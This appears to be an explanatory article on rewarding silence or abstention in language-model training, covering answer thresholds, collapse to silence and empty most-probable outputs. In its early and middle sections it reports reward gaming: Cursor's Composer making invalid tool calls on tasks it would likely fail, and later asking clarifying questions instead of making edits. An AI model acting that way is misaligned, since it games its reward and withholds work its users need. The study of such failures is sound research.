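# Rewarding silence without training a small language model to output nothing

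## Silence, abstention and empty output

A language model normally answers every prompt, including those it will get wrong. Developers who prefer no answer to a wrong one can reward silence during training, or at least not penalize it. But a model can also earn this reward by withholding every answer, and the simplest way to do that is to output nothing. Several small models have learned to do this in training.

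Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, a test of how models handle unanswerable questions, give the example of a dog owner whose vet has prescribed prednisone at 5 mg per kilogram and who asks how much to give. Nobody can name the dose, because the owner has not said what the dog weighs. A model might fail to name it in any of four ways:

- It emits the end-of-sequence token, the token that stops generation, before anything else, and the owner sees an empty reply.
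- It emits a special token that its developers have reserved for silence.
- It writes "I don't know", or some other fixed phrase to that effect.
- It produces something broken, such as a page of blank lines or a calculation that hits the length limit before it reaches a dose.

The owner gets no dose in any of these cases. Whether training can treat them differently depends on the scoring code. A special token is the easiest to score, because a single comparison shows whether the model emitted it. In *Knowing When to Quit*, Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026) make it a separate action that ends generation and earns a fixed reward. Scoring a phrase such as "I don't know" requires a list of accepted wordings or a second model as judge. Kirichenko and colleagues used Llama 3.1 8B as their judge, and it was right on 88% of a hand-labelled sample. A grader that only checks for a final answer gives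 the empty reply, the blank page and the unfinished calculation the same score, and the developer may never have decided what that score should be.

Cursor, which makes a code editor, had this problem with its coding model, Composer. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that they at first discarded training examples in which the model made an invalid tool call, so it received no penalty for them. Composer began making invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, and stopped only when the team counted those calls as failures.

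*Silence* means that the model withholds an answer, whether by an empty output, a special token or a fixed phrase. An *empty output* is a response with no visible content, usually because the end-of-sequence token came first. A truncated calculation is neither, since the model was answering when it reached its length limit. *Abstention* is silence chosen as an action that the training setup recognises and scores. The literature often uses the word more loosely. *Know Your Limits*, a survey by Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024), defines abstention as refusal to answer and includes expressions of uncertainty, but it classes a response that ignores the question as a failure to follow instructions. Kirichenko and colleagues also count detailed replies that answer part of the question, so abstention rates from different papers may not measure the same behaviour.

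A model shows *restraint* when it stays silent mainly on prompts where an answer would have been wrong or unwanted, and can still answer the others. *Streaming Tax* (2026), a study of models adapted to watch live video, reports a clear case of silence without restraint. A model called MMDuet scored 0.8% on a standard set of video questions because it hardly ever replied, even to questions it could answer. When forced to answer from the same memory, it scored 66.0%, about the same as its 65.6% on recorded video.

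Any accuracy figure for a model that may stay silent needs to come with the model's *coverage*, the share of prompts it answers. Davidov and colleagues tested a Phi-3 model of about 4 billion parameters on olympiad mathematics, where it solves 16% of problems if it attempts them all. With a rule that stops unpromising attempts, it finished 10% of the problems and got 64% of those right. Out of 100 problems, that is about six correct answers and four wrong ones, compared with 16 correct and 84 wrong without the rule.

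### How a model writes, stops and learns

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again. It stops when it picks the end-of-sequence token or the text reaches a maximum length. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. An empty output normally consists of the end-of-sequence token alone, so its probability is the probability of picking that token first.

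A model therefore has to emit something at every turn, even when it should keep quiet, as Nama, Mendi and colleagues (2026) point out in *When2Speak*. They train models to take part in group chats and use a greater-than sign to represent silence, a convention they adopt from *DiscussLLM* (Patel, Melvin and colleagues, 2025). In *DiscussLLM*, the software stops generating as soon as the model emits that sign. If the first token is anything else, the model continues until it emits the end-of-sequence token.

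*Likelihood training* raises the probability of given target text. For each target token the trainer takes the probability that the model assigned to it, given everything before it, and adds the negative logarithm to a loss:

loss = − Σ log p(token i | tokens before i)

A target token with probability 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, and one with probability 0.9 adds 0.11. Training adjusts the model's weights to reduce the total loss. If the end-of-sequence token is among the targets, the model learns where to stop the same way it learns what to write. The loss has no term for truth, so training makes a wrong answer or an empty output more likely if that is the target.

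Reinforcement learning replaces the target text with a score. In its policy-gradient form, the model samples responses, a reward function scores them, and the trainer changes the weights so as to raise the probability of responses that scored well and lower that of responses that scored badly. The update follows from an identity for the gradient of the average reward R over responses y to a prompt x:

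gradient of average R = average of [ R(x, y) × gradient of log p(y | x) ]

The average on the right runs over the model's own samples. If the model never samples a response, including silence, that response receives no reinforcement, however good it would have been. Because probabilities sum to one, lowering the probability of a wrong answer raises the probability of other responses, including silence. The samples also have to come from the current version of the model. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) describes deploying each new version to users and waiting 1.5 to 2 hours for new data before the next update.

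Most such training includes a *KL anchor*, a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The trainer subtracts β log[p_new(y | x) / p_base(y | x)] from the reward of each sampled response, where β sets the strength of the penalty. Averaged over the new model's samples, the penalty is β times KL(new, base), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, note that the standard method for tuning chat models on human feedback uses KL(new, base). This divergence stays finite when the new model stops giving answers that the base model gave, whereas KL(base, new) grows without limit.

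*Group-normalised training*, usually called GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), scores each response relative to others sampled for the same prompt. The trainer samples a group of responses, eight in the work of Nama and colleagues, then subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Suppose one of the eight is correct and earns 1, four are wrong and earn −1, and three are silent and earn 0. The mean is −0.375 and the standard deviation about 0.70, so the correct answer scores about 1.98, each wrong one −0.90 and each silent one 0.54. Although silence earned 0, the update makes it more likely because the four wrong answers pull the group mean below zero. If all eight responses earn the same reward, every score is zero and the rewards provide no training signal for that prompt.

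### Where silence is wanted

Unanswerable questions are the best-studied case. Kirichenko and colleagues sort them into six overlapping kinds:

- questions to which nobody knows the answer;
- questions that rest on a false premise;
- questions whose answers may have changed since the model's training;
- questions that depend on personal viewpoint;
- questions about a situation with a key detail missing, such as the dog's weight;
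- questions that leave the user's intention unclear.

On more than 35,000 such questions, they found that model size made almost no difference to how often models abstained, and that extra training for step-by-step reasoning made abstention worse by 24% on average. Those results concern models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, which newer ones have long since replaced. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) still calls the abstention of current models poor, but it cites this benchmark and the survey by Wen and colleagues for the claim, so it adds no independent measurement. Wen and colleagues distinguish questions that have no answer from questions whose answer the particular model probably doesn't know. Penalties for wrong answers are aimed largely at the second kind, for which the right amount of abstention varies between models.

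In a group conversation, a model with something useful to say may still do better to keep quiet, because someone else is about to say it or because speaking would interrupt. Nama and colleagues built synthetic group chats in which the assistant should speak less than twice per conversation on average, and in 86% of the cases where it should speak, nobody has addressed it. In *When Should AI Chime In?*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked the participants in 35 real chats where they would have welcomed a given message. Models that had to decide live, turn by turn, placed 46.4% of messages before any participant would have accepted them, and people from outside the conversation placed 39.7% too early. Only 44 of the 1,091 judgments were that the message should not appear at all, so staying silent in these chats mostly means delaying a message rather than withholding it.

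Silence is correct even more often in live video. A streaming model receives a few frames at a time and decides after each batch whether to speak. Li, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Answering*, report that silence is the correct decision in 94.9% to 96.7% of cases in their training data, depending on the stage of training. *InteractionBench* (2026), a test for such systems, polls the model every second, accepts silence as a valid reply each time and includes videos on which the model should never speak.

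The same decision arises when a code editor offers to complete a programmer's line. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain describe a simplified reward of 0.75 for a suggestion that the user accepts, −0.25 for one that the user rejects, and 0 for showing nothing. According to the company's own figures, the model they trained with a more elaborate version made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. If both are relative changes on comparable traffic, users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), and almost all of the suggestions eliminated were ones users would have rejected.

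### What the reward cannot see

A reward for silence depends only on the output. It is the same whether the withheld answer would have been right or wrong, and whether the model's silence depended on the prompt or it would have output nothing for any prompt. Another part of the objective has to distinguish abstention from a failure to answer.

Suppose a model would answer 30 of 100 prompts correctly and the other 70 wrongly, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for silence. Answering every prompt earns −40, silence on every prompt earns 0, and answering only the 30 earns 30. Training could therefore add up to 70 points. The model can gain 40 of them without telling prompts apart, by making silence more likely on every prompt. To gain the other 30, it must learn which prompts it can answer correctly. The reward for correct answers trains it to do this, but it receives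 that reward only while it still samples answers to those prompts.

In a *collapse to silence*, training leaves the model silent on nearly all prompts, including those it can answer. Che and colleagues produced this in a 1.5-billion-parameter model, which still got the questions it had stayed silent on right when forced to answer. Their 7-billion-parameter model also collapsed but recovered late in training. Collapse can also happen without a reward. The *MOSS-VL Technical Report* (2026) describes likelihood training on video streams in which silent moments vastly outnumber spoken ones. With uniform weights, the model "simply learns to stay silent".

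Composer showed a milder form of this in commercial use. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, and code it did not write could not lower the score. According to Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, the model began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Some of those questions were presumably worth asking, but nothing in the reward discouraged asking more. The rate of editing fell steeply until the team noticed the drop in their monitoring and changed the reward.

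Most of the direct evidence on collapse comes from small models, here meaning those with roughly 45 million to 8 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Results can differ a good deal within that range. Nama and colleagues applied the same likelihood training to models of several sizes. Those with 1 and 3 billion parameters stayed silent on every turn, while those with 4 and 8 billion still spoke but missed about half of the turns that called for speech.

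## Which reward values make silence the best choice

Suppose a correct answer earns c, a wrong answer earns w and silence earns s, with c larger than w. A model whose answer to a prompt has probability p of being correct earns pc + (1 − p)w on average if it answers, and s if it stays silent. Answering earns more when

p > (s − w) / (c − w)

The right-hand side is the *answer threshold*, the probability of being correct above which answering has a higher expected reward than silence. With rewards of 1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for silence, the threshold is 0.5. Raising the reward for silence to 0.5 raises the threshold to 0.75. If the reward for silence is 1, the same as for a correct answer, the threshold is 1, and even an answer that is certain to be correct only ties with silence.

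Silence can be the best choice even when wrong answers carry no penalty. If a correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns 0 and silence earns 0.1, a model that maximises its reward will stay silent on every prompt where its chance of answering correctly is below 0.1. A small model may face many such prompts.

Adding the same number to all three rewards, or multiplying all three by the same positive number, leaves the threshold where it was. As long as silence earns less than a correct answer, any set of rewards can therefore be rescaled so that a correct answer earns 1 and silence earns 0. A wrong answer then costs the *error penalty*, written λ:

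λ = (s − w) / (c − s), answer threshold = λ / (1 + λ)

| Correct | Wrong | Silence | Equivalent λ | Answer threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.1 |
| 0.75 | −0.25 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | −1 | 0.5 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 1 | −3 | 0 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 1 | −9 | 0 | 9 | 0.9 |
| 1 | −1 | 1 | no finite value | 1 |

Giving silence a reward of 0.5 when the error penalty is 1 thus sets the same threshold as tripling the penalty and giving silence no reward. In group-normalised training, the two versions produce identical scores because the normalisation cancels shifts and changes of scale. Without it, the version with the tripled penalty outweighs a KL anchor more easily because its rewards are further apart.

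### Chow's rule

The threshold predates language models. In *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, Chow (1970) derived the best rule for a pattern-recognition system that may decline to classify an input. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* describes a cost-based form of this rule, in which the best classifier rejects an input when its expected cost of error exceeds the cost of rejection. If an error costs 1 and a rejection costs d, the classifier should reject when 1 − p > d, or p < 1 − d. Setting c = 0, w = −1 and s = −d in the formula above gives the same result. A rejection cost of 0.25 corresponds to an error penalty of 3.

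Chow's rule rejects the fewest inputs for a given error rate, provided the system knows the true probabilities. *Multiple Reject Thresholds*, which used images from several kinds of remote sensor, showed that the rule is no longer optimal when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposed a separate threshold for each class. Language models have the same problem. Suppose λ is 3 and a model acts as if each answer in a batch were 90% likely to be right, when only 60% of them are. It will answer, because 90% is above the 75% threshold, and lose an average of 0.6 points per prompt (0.6 − 3 × 0.4).

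### Why ordinary grading rewards guessing

Most tests of language models award 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, which puts the answer threshold at zero. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that silence is then never the best response, whatever the model believes, because some answer always has a chance of being right and a wrong answer loses no points. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined are graded this way. The tenth, WildBench, uses a model to rate responses from 1 to 10, and its instructions suggest that "I don't know" may score lower than a fair answer containing invented facts.

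Developers choose between models and training methods largely by these scores, so the authors conclude that the scores help confident errors persist. They argue from incentives and don't measure how much of the problem those incentives cause. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the later version in *Nature*, gives some evidence that accuracy can favour the less reliable model. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost everything and got more than three-quarters wrong. Its accuracy was still slightly higher than that of GPT-5-mini, which made far fewer errors because it often abstained.

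They propose penalizing errors and stating the penalty in the question. A threshold of t requires a penalty of t/(1 − t), which is 1 for a threshold of 0.5, 3 for 0.75 and 9 for 0.9. (The 2025 preprint prints 2 for 0.75, but its formula gives 3, the value in the *Nature* version.) Stating the penalty lets one model, in principle, do best at both 0.5 and 0.9. Otherwise, a model that suits a threshold of 0.5 will answer too often when the threshold is 0.9.

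Kalai and colleagues tried this on SimpleQA with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, all since superseded. They also tested a precaution in which the model answers twice and abstains if it judges the answers inconsistent. When the question did not mention scoring, the precaution lowered Gemini's accuracy from 71% to 61% but raised its score at a penalty of 1 from 0.43 to 0.52. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have dropped the precaution. When the question stated the scoring, the precaution improved the score of all four models at every penalty, including zero, where they used the second answer to choose a better guess instead of abstaining.

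At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the precaution, even though the question included the scoring rule and they abstained more as the penalty rose. A program that replied "I don't know" 4,326 times would have scored 0, higher than any of them. A model could have scored above 0 by answering only the questions it was very likely to get right, so total silence wasn't the best strategy available. But silence would have scored higher than what these models actually did, and that alone can be enough for a reward to push a model towards silence.

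### Choosing the threshold first

A developer can also choose the threshold t first and derive the rewards from it. If silence earns 0, a correct answer 1 − t and a wrong one −t, answering earns p − t on average, which is positive exactly when p exceeds t. Jackson and colleagues use this method to explain the reward for Tab, Cursor's code-completion model. They wanted a suggestion to appear when the user had at least a 25% chance of accepting it, which gives the rewards of 0.75, −0.25 and 0 described earlier. Putting these into the formula gives the intended threshold, (0 + 0.25)/(0.75 + 0.25) = 0.25. The penalty for a rejected suggestion is a third of the reward for an accepted one, so the model should show many suggestions that users will probably reject.

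The 25% threshold applies to the simplified reward. The reward Cursor actually used also depends on the suggestion's size and the chance to jump elsewhere in the code and suggest more, and the company gives no threshold for it. Cursor compares its method with that of GitHub Copilot, a rival product. According to a 2022 analysis of Copilot's code, a separate small model calculated a score from 11 inputs, including the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion, and Copilot showed nothing if the score was below 15%. The Cursor team guesses that this score estimated the chance of acceptance. If so, the filter was equivalent to an error penalty of about 0.18. Even if the filter suppressed too many suggestions, it could not train the model that wrote them to stop.

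All these rewards treat an answer as right or wrong as a whole. A biography makes many claims, and some may be true while others are false. Piché, Milios and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs can learn self-restraint through iterative self-reflection*, award 1 point for each true claim, subtract λ for each false one and give 0 for declining to write. The user sets a target accuracy, ρ. A text of N claims with exactly that accuracy earns

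ρN − λ(1 − ρ)N

which is zero when λ = ρ/(1 − ρ), so the target accuracy is again the answer threshold. With a target of 0.8, each false claim costs 4 points. A biography with nine true claims and one false one earns 5, while one with seven true and three false loses 5.

The model can leave out individual claims instead of withholding the whole text. A claim raises the expected total only if its chance of being true exceeds the target, so the best response contains all the claims that meet this condition and no others. Silence is best only when none do. Earlier work scored texts by the average accuracy of their claims, which gives one true claim the same score as ten and so provides no reason to write more than one.

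Because the model cannot look up facts, Piché and colleagues had it use its own drafts to estimate which claims are true. It wrote several drafts, split them into claims, and rated from 0 to 100 how well each claim agreed with a sample of the other text. Claims rated above the target went into the prompt for the next round of drafts. The researchers then added a refusal, scored 0, to each batch and trained the model to prefer the best response over the worst. The refusal was the best response if every draft had a negative score.

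The experiments used Llama 2 and Mistral models of 7 billion parameters, on biographies and accounts of historical events. The trained Llama made more claims than a 70-billion-parameter Llama instructed to be careful, and was at least as accurate. The trained Mistral was more accurate than every alternative tested, and made almost as many claims as a model trained on average accuracy. A larger model with access to the Wikipedia articles did the grading. Small models can therefore be trained on a reward with a threshold without learning to output nothing, at least when the training compares finished drafts with a refusal. However, a false claim that the model repeats in every draft will look reliable in its self-rating.

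### When total silence is the optimum

Whether total silence is the best solution depends on when the trainer pays for silence and what it pays for answers.

An *unconditional silence bonus* gives every answer the same reward, right or wrong, and gives silence a higher one. Here c equals w, so the formula gives no threshold, and total silence is the unique optimum. Penalizing bad output without rewarding good output has nearly the same effect. If wrong answers get −1 and both correct answers and silence get 0, the threshold is 1, so a model that is never quite certain does best by never answering. Adding a silence bonus to a reward that does grade answers raises s, and total silence becomes optimal once s reaches c.

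A *fixed abstention payoff* gives silence the same value on every prompt, between the values of a wrong and a correct answer. Total silence is optimal only if the model's chance of success is not above the threshold on any prompt, because otherwise the model would earn more by answering the prompts above it. A small model on difficult material may have no prompts above the threshold. If λ is 1 and the model's chance of success never exceeds 0.4, total silence earns the most reward until the model improves. The developer can check for this before training by sampling several answers to each prompt and counting how many are right.

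Total silence can also score higher than a model's current behaviour even when silence is far from optimal, as in the earlier example of a model that can answer 30 prompts in 100. A model that answers everything and gets a share a right earns a − λ(1 − a) per prompt. This is less than the zero it would earn for silence when λ exceeds a/(1 − a). The break-even penalty is 1 at 50% accuracy, and 0.19 for the Phi-3 model that solved 16% of olympiad problems in the work of Davidov and colleagues. With a penalty of 1, that model would lose 0.68 points per problem by attempting them all and nothing by attempting none. A penalty that seems moderate for a strong model can therefore make total silence a large improvement for a weak one.

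Lowering the penalty λ below break-even removes the advantage of always staying silent, but it also lowers the confidence threshold for answering. At 16% accuracy, a penalty of 0.19 favors answering whenever the model has more than a 16% chance of being correct, so the model will still answer many prompts that it will probably get wrong. No single value of λ avoids both problems for a model that is usually wrong.

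A *label-conditional payoff* rewards silence only on prompts labeled as calling for it. On other prompts, silence earns no more than a wrong answer, so the threshold there is zero. If a model can distinguish the two kinds of prompt, it gains nothing by staying silent on the second kind, and total silence is not optimal.

If the model can't tell them apart, the balance of the data matters. Suppose a prompt calls for silence with probability q, and the trainer awards 1 for silence on those prompts, 1 for a correct answer on the others, and 0 for everything else. Silence earns q on average and answering earns (1 − q)p. Answering pays only when

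q < p / (1 + p)

Even a model that always answers correctly should therefore speak only if it estimates that silence is less than 50% likely to be right. In the live-video data of Li and colleagues, silence is right about 95% of the time, so a model that never spoke would earn about 95% of the available points under this reward. To earn the remaining 5% as well, a model would have to recognise the moments that call for speech. A larger reward for correct speech would reduce the advantage of silence. If a correct answer earned 19 points on data with that balance, a model that never spoke would score the same as one that spoke at every moment and answered correctly whenever speech was called for.

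Labels for when to stay silent are also harder to get if they depend on what the model knows. The developer has to test the model to produce them, and the labels can go out of date as training changes the model.

### Silence as a way to avoid running on

In an informal experiment from April 2026, Thalamus, a transformer with 45 million parameters, learned to stay silent on some prompts even though silence scored lower than any single-character guess. Its task was to repeat a single character drawn from a set of 1,409. It earned 10 points for the correct character, 2 points for another character of the right type and 1 point for a character of the wrong type. It lost 2 points for an empty output, and a wrong output longer than one character lost one point per character.

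After 200 steps of reinforcement learning, Thalamus output nothing in 243 of the 1,409 cases, or 17%. It gave exactly the right character in 14.6%, and in about 60 cases it wrote a short string that included the right character. Most of the remaining 900 or so outputs were probably single characters of the right type but incorrect, since the evaluation found no characters of the wrong type and no long wrong outputs.

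These reward values make guessing better than silence however unsure the model is, which contradicts the developer's explanation that silence is optimal when the model is unsure. A one-character guess earns 10 if it is correct and 1 if it is as wrong as possible, while silence earns −2. Even in that worst case, the model should guess whenever its probability of being correct is above (−2 − 1)/(10 − 1), or about −0.33. Every probability is above this threshold, so the model should always guess.

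Silence pays only if an attempt to answer might run on. Suppose the model risks a 100-character output with probability r and otherwise writes a character of the wrong type. Its expected reward is

(1 − r) × 1 − 100r = 1 − 101r

This falls below −2 when r exceeds 3/101, so a 3% chance of running on is enough to make silence the better choice. The threshold is 3.9% for a model sure to get the type right but not the character, and 10.9% for one sure of the exact character. So a model could know the answer and still earn the most reward by staying silent, because it does not reliably stop. Its silence would then reflect trouble with the end-of-sequence token more than what it knew.

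Even this explanation is incomplete, because long wrong outputs had disappeared from the evaluation by step 200. If they had also become rare in training, Thalamus was now losing at least 3 points by staying silent on each of the 243 prompts. It may have learned to stay silent earlier, when it still produced long wrong outputs, and not yet unlearned it. The experiment was also a single run. The developer did not force Thalamus to answer the characters it had skipped, so there is no evidence that it would have got them wrong. There is also no count of empty outputs from before the reinforcement learning, so some of the silence may predate it.

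## How likely a model is to output nothing before any silence reward

A language model gives every token some probability at every position, so it can emit the end-of-sequence token first and output nothing even if nobody has rewarded silence. Several translation and language models would output nothing only about once in 10,000 responses, and two small chat models measured in January 2026 would do so about once in several billion. Yet on many prompts the empty output is more probable than any other single response.

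Both can be true because the probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If each token in a 30-token answer has a probability of 0.5 given the tokens before it, the whole answer has a probability of 0.5³⁰, or about one in a billion. If the end-of-sequence token has a probability of one in 10,000 at the first position, the empty output is about 100,000 times as likely as this answer. Random sampling will still produce some text 9,999 times out of 10,000, because the rest of the probability is spread over an enormous number of different answers. But a search for the most probable response will find the empty output.

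For an answer of n tokens, let g be the geometric mean of the token probabilities. The empty output is more probable than that answer when

p(empty) > gⁿ

With p(empty) at one in 10,000, this holds for answers of at least 14 tokens if g is 0.5, and at least 88 tokens if g is 0.9. Statisticians call the most probable outcome the *mode*, and it can be very unlike a typical outcome. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads, even though its probability is less than one in 10^22.

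### Empty translations

The first counts of how often a model's most probable output is empty came from machine translation. Translation software normally uses beam search, which extends several partial translations and keeps the best few at each step. Beam search is fast but can miss the most probable translation. Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, wrote a search that always finds it. Adding a token can't raise a translation's probability, so their program could abandon any partial translation that was already less probable than the best complete one found so far.

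An exact search for the most probable German translations of 2,169 English sentences, using a standard English–German model, returned an empty translation for 51.8% of them. Beam search with ten partial translations never returned an empty one, because it missed the most probable translation for more than half of the sentences. Its output scored 30.3 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with a human translation, while the exact search scored 2.1. Empty translations were most common for long sentences, including almost every sentence of more than 40 tokens. With a larger and more accurate model, the most probable translation was still empty for 25.8% of the sentences.

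Stahlberg and Byrne saw this as a serious failure of the models, which translated well only because the search was imperfect. Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, replied that the mode is a poor guide to what a model has learned. They drew 1,000 random samples per sentence from models for six translation directions. Depending on the direction, 2.8% to 33.3% of test sentences had at least one empty translation among their samples. Those sentences had 1.2 empty translations on average, so the overall rate was roughly 3 to 40 per 100,000 samples. Eikema and Aziz did not search for the modes of their own models, but they accepted that many were probably empty.

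### Where the probability comes from

Shi, Xiao and Knight (2020), in *Why Neural Machine Translation Prefers Empty Outputs*, removed every sentence pair with an empty side from their English–German training data, but their models still gave the empty translation a probability of about one in 10,000. They traced the cases where the empty translation was the most probable output partly to label smoothing, a common way to reduce overconfidence. Label smoothing trains the model to give the correct token a probability of, say, 90% and to spread the other 10% over the rest of the vocabulary.

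Label smoothing slightly lowers the probability of each token, and the reductions add up over a sentence. In the German–English model without smoothing, a typical 20-word translation had a log probability of about −8.0, compared with −8.94 for the empty translation. With smoothing, the figures were −10.2 and −9.41, so the empty translation became the more probable of the two even though its own probability had fallen. But smoothing was not the main cause of empty translations, since a very wide beam search on 200 sentences produced them 43% of the time without smoothing and 52.5% with it.

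The other cause Shi and colleagues found was that every sentence ends with the same end-of-sequence token, whatever its length. The model has to learn a high probability for that token at the right position and a low one everywhere else, and some of the probability of stopping at familiar lengths carries over to lengths that never occur in training, including zero. When they kept only the English–German pairs with the more common lengths, the share of empty translations fell from 42.5% to 1%. In the German–English model, using a different end token for each sentence length cut the share from 52.5% to 2.5% and the probability of stopping at the first position from about 8 in 100,000 to less than one in 10 trillion.

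Training data can also contain real empty outputs. Europarl, a collection of European Parliament proceedings, is often used to train translation systems. *Making the Most of your Model* (Yoshida, 2023) found that 0.39% of its German–English pairs have German text but no English. A model that learned this rate perfectly would output nothing about once in 256 attempts. The empty output would then be the single most likely output for any sentence with more than about 256 equally good translations, and eight independent choices between two wordings are enough to produce about that many.

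### Why open-ended prompts are worse

Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, turned this into a general argument. Suppose a prompt has N good responses, all equally likely, and M bad ones, also equally likely, and a fraction ε of the training examples are bad. In a perfectly trained model, each good response has probability (1 − ε)/N and each bad one ε/M. A bad response is therefore the mode when

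ε > 1 / (1 + N/M)

If a sentence has 20 good translations and 10 bad outputs, a third of the data would have to be bad for a bad output to become the mode, the single most likely output. If a scientific paper has 2¹⁰⁰ acceptable abstracts and 10 bad outputs, a fraction of 7.9 × 10⁻³⁰ is enough. The required fraction depends on the entropy of the good responses, meaning how widely the probability spreads over them. An empty mode therefore doesn't prove that training went wrong.

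They then used exact search on five models, all since superseded. Alpaca and Guanaco are versions of LLaMA that other researchers had fine-tuned to follow instructions.

| Model | Task | Prompts with an empty mode | Average probability of an empty output |
|---|---|---|---|
| MarianMT | Chinese–English translation | 57.7% | about 1 in 10,000 |
| GPT-2, 345 million parameters | last sentence of a short story | 28.7% | 4 to 5 in 10,000 |
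| LLaMA, 7 billion | instructions | 70.7% | 1.1 in 10,000 |
| Alpaca, 7 billion | instructions | 16.0% | 1.8 in 100,000 |
| Guanaco, 7 billion | instructions | 7.7% | 2.5 in 1,000,000 |

GPT-2 was the most likely of the five models to output nothing, but it had fewer empty modes than MarianMT or LLaMA, presumably because a one-sentence ending leaves less room for variation. The effect of entropy is clearer in MarianMT, the translation model. As the source sentences grew longer, the probability of an empty output fell slightly, from about 10 to 9 in 100,000, but empty modes became more common. Longer sentences have more good translations, so each translation gets a smaller share of the probability.

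Whether a model's mode, its single most likely output, is empty depends on more than length. When Yoshida instructed Alpaca to recite the Declaration of Independence, the mode was the first 151 tokens of the preamble. When the instruction was to write a brief paragraph on the benefits of attending Arizona State University, the mode was empty. Such a paragraph can be written in a vast number of ways, while there is only one correct way to recite the Declaration.

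A fixed phrase can become the mode, just as an empty output can. In Alpaca's training data, only 28 of 52,000 examples (about 0.05%) include a placeholder tag meaning "no output", yet the tag was the mode for 46 of the 1,000 test prompts. Yoshida argues that a stock refusal could be the mode even when the model has only a 1% chance of refusing. The same would apply to "I don't know".

The entropy argument explains why a small probability of silence is enough to make it the mode, but not where that probability comes from. For GPT-2, noisy data is an unlikely source because the stories were clean. Yoshida attributes the probability to model error, probably left over from GPT-2's original training. In Shi and colleagues' work, the source was the shared end-of-sequence token.

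Even when a model's most probable output is empty, it can still favor good text among longer outputs. Yoshida and colleagues searched for the most probable output of a given length and almost always found fluent, relevant sentences, as long as the length was sufficient. For a Chinese headline about a bombing in Thailand, the empty translation had a probability of about one in 2,700. The most probable 12-token translation, "The bombing of the Thai tourist zone killed four people", had a probability of about one in 15,000. Results were worse for LLaMA. When they blocked its empty output, the most probable output for 17.2% of prompts was a stray fragment of typesetting code.

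### Methods that choose the most probable output

Any method that selects or rewards finished responses by their total log probability can end up favouring silence. Examples include a very wide beam search and a program that ranks several candidates by probability. Likelihood training does not have this problem, because it raises the probability of text it is given and does not choose the text. Greedy generation, which takes the most probable token at each step, also avoids empty output as long as some token is more probable than the end token at the first position.

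Dividing the log probability by the number of tokens removes most of the advantage. In the earlier example, the empty output has a log probability of −9.2 and the 30-token answer has −20.8. Per token, the empty output stays at −9.2 because it is one token long, while the answer rises to −0.69. When Stahlberg and Byrne divided by length in their exact search, the translations returned to about the right length. However, on the sentences short enough to test, these translations scored slightly worse than those from ordinary beam search, at 36.4 BLEU against 37.0.

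In reinforcement learning, a reward equal to the total log probability under the starting model would teach a new model to produce the starting model's mode, its single most likely output. For LLaMA, that would mean silence on 70.7% of the instructions in the table. A KL anchor, KL(new, base), also rewards log probability under the starting model, but it subtracts the new model's own log probability. The reward from the anchor alone is therefore highest when the new model matches the starting model's whole distribution, including how rarely it outputs nothing.

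Some developers reward a model for its own confidence because then they don't need a judge. In *Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward*, Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026) tried this on open-ended writing. They fine-tuned a model on good examples, then rewarded it according to the log probability that this fine-tuned version gave to each token. At any point in a text, picking the most probable next token gives the highest expected reward, so training pushes the model towards a single predictable continuation. The text becomes more formulaic and less varied, an effect they call *triviality bias*.

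The model did not fall silent, partly because Wang, Hou and colleagues averaged the reward over the tokens in a response, which removes the advantage of an empty output. They also included a human-quality reference text in each group of responses and used a KL anchor. The damage was mild. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, the confidence reward raised eight of nine writing scores, judged by larger models, above those of the fine-tuned model. A correction that gives extra weight to the less predictable tokens typical of good writing raised all nine further. Rewarding total rather than average log probability would carry a much greater risk of silence, but they did not test this.

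### Measurements on Gemma

The models in the table date from 2023 or earlier. *The Silence of the LLaMbs*, an informal blog post from January 2026, tests two later chat models from Google, Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters and Gemma 3 with 1 billion, on 60 prompts. Of these, 20 were ordinary questions, 20 were requests for silence and 20 were edge cases, such as a prompt with no text. The probability of stopping at the first position was about 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ for Gemma 2 and 2.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ for Gemma 3.

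Six prompts were exceptions. Among them, "Your response should be empty" gave the highest probability of an empty reply, 0.58%. More forceful requests raised Gemma 2's probability to as much as 3.34%, but the model actually output a line break. The architecture does allow an empty reply, since the model stopped immediately when 50 was added to the stop token's raw score.

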